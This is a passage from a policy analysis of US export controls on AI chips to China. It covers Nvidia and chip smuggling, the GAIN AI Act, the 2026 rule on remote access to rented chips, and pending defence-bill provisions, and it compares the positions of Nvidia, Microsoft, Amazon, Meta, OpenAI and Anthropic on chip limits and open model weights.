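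Nvidia has a financial reason to be slow to address smuggling, because it earns money from the chips it sells even if they are later smuggled. In 2025 it dismissed some accounts of smuggling as tall tales. At the hearing, Huang told senators that he regretfully did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

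AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about two kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that would be some 750,000 chips, almost 3,000 times as many as in the disputed documents about Moonshot's rented servers. If they all worked together at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in a few days. The chips are probably split among many owners, so no single developer could do this. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, tracking would address a major weakness in the controls.

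### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. In the invented example, this would help American cloud companies and hurt Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill and that officials from Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Both reports fit the prediction, though the evidence for Amazon is weaker because it did not support the bill publicly.

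Supporters of the bill argued that American companies, including start-ups and universities, should not have to wait for chips while Nvidia served buyers in China. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. If Nvidia was right, the priority rule would rarely have changed who got a chip, but it could still have objected to the paperwork and to losing sales while it waited for American buyers to decide.

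Congress left the bill out of the final defence legislation in December 2025. Faisal reports that Nvidia had lobbied to keep it out, with White House backing. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on chips such as Nvidia's H200. Part of that idea survived in a weaker form in January 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell these chips to China and began to judge applications case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), these sales require certification that supply in the United States is sufficient. American buyers' access therefore depends on exporters' certifications and officials' judgement.

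Microsoft has been less keen on controls that affect its own data centres. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to loosen President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips went to many friendly countries. Microsoft argued that the limits would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers, much as Nvidia argues about China itself. Loosening limits on where Microsoft could install chips would give it more to work with, as would putting Chinese buyers behind American ones, which it supported.

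### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has asked for some of the strictest controls. In April 2025 it urged the government to keep the AI Diffusion Rule, reduce the number of chips some countries could buy without a licence, and spend more on enforcement. Its public argument is Amodei's warning about authoritarian governments, though the controls would also protect its sales.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies controlled by Chinese owners, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than immediate sales, although the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train on Claude's outputs.

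OpenAI has the same commercial reason to want its competitors to be short of chips, but Sam Altman has been less enthusiastic about export controls. In August 2025 he told reporters that he doubted the controls would work, since China might build its own factories or find other ways around them. The two companies' shared business model does not explain this difference, just as it did not explain their differences over the California bill and the July 2026 letter.

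### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, had concluded in 2009 that selling access to computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS (2026) said its new rule on remote access was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

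The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

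An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. Without a licence, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to adapt models and serve many customers, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as a whole. Training a large model needs closely connected chips, but a company can run separate copies of a finished model in different places. Under the rule as Morrison Foerster describes it, a Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do roughly this, training at home and running their models overseas. Their training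 would then depend more on Huawei's chips and smuggled ones.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers. AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Data centres may be able to rent some of the chips involved to other customers. Online shops and social media companies can keep using rented chips for recommendation systems, which the rule exempts.

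The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. American companies may well be less likely to pass chips to China, but the exemption also benefits Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

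Nvidia stands to lose from both parts, since Chinese companies that rent chips add to demand even when someone else buys the machines. Unusually, the rule's text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council instead of BIS. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and these should show more fully who supports the rule and who wants to change it.

### The defence bill

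Congress may soon put stricter controls into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already accepted them and Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell family to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use of advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips abroad. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and give America's partners 150 days to adopt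 similar rules.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Both companies had signed the July letter in favour of open weights, so they took both positions the theory predicts for chip makers. The former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) also argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

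By December Nvidia's position was less clear, and Banks complained that Huang was "now" saying he supported the legislation after Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a ban would barely change its forecasts. But it would remove the chance that a friendlier administration would reopen the market within those 18 months.

The bills have support from both parties. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three and argues that Huang has put profit ahead of national security. She says in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) that she has not met a single American who thinks the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States. Scott says the race with China is "not some esoteric debate about open or closed systems",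 though open releases also affect that race.

### Open models and strict chip controls together

Meta has most clearly endorsed both export controls on chips and open models. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* (2026) quotes his August 2026 essay as saying that the controls had successfully slowed foreign laboratories "during this critical period" and that the United States should continue them. Nolan reported that Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted American ones to be the best in the world.

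The theory predicts that an ordinary application company will be less interested in chip controls. But Meta also buys enormous numbers of chips and sells access to models that compete with Moonshot's, so it gains in two ways if Chinese companies can buy fewer chips. The table compares Meta's positions with those of other companies.

| Company | Open weights | Limits on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
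| Nvidia | Supports | Long opposed sales limits; now promises to comply and track chips |
| AMD | Supports | Lobbied to soften the 2026 bill |
| Microsoft | Supports | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
| Amazon | Supports | Reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act in private |
| Meta | Supports, but keeps its best models closed | Supports |
| OpenAI | Supports, but keeps its best models closed | Altman doubted they would work |
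| Anthropic | Opposes a ban, releases no weights | Strongly supports |

Meta and Microsoft favour both open models and at least some limits on chip exports to China, and Amazon probably does too. Microsoft and Amazon support the GAIN AI Act, but they may not want every control in the 2026 bills. This combination makes good business sense for all three companies because they get free models to use or host and face fewer competing buyers for chips.

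Supporting both chip controls and open models makes sense as public policy if the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead in computing power, because releasing a model's weights doesn't supply anyone with chips. But if the controls are meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from the Chinese army, releasing an open model with that ability defeats their purpose.

The conflict is small while the strongest open models are Chinese, but it would grow if American ones became the strongest, as Zuckerberg wants. Meta could limit the conflict by openly releasing only models that are no more capable than the free ones already available, but the new rule on rented chips does not require this. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting some model weights. The government had never enforced those controls, and they had exempted published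 weights.
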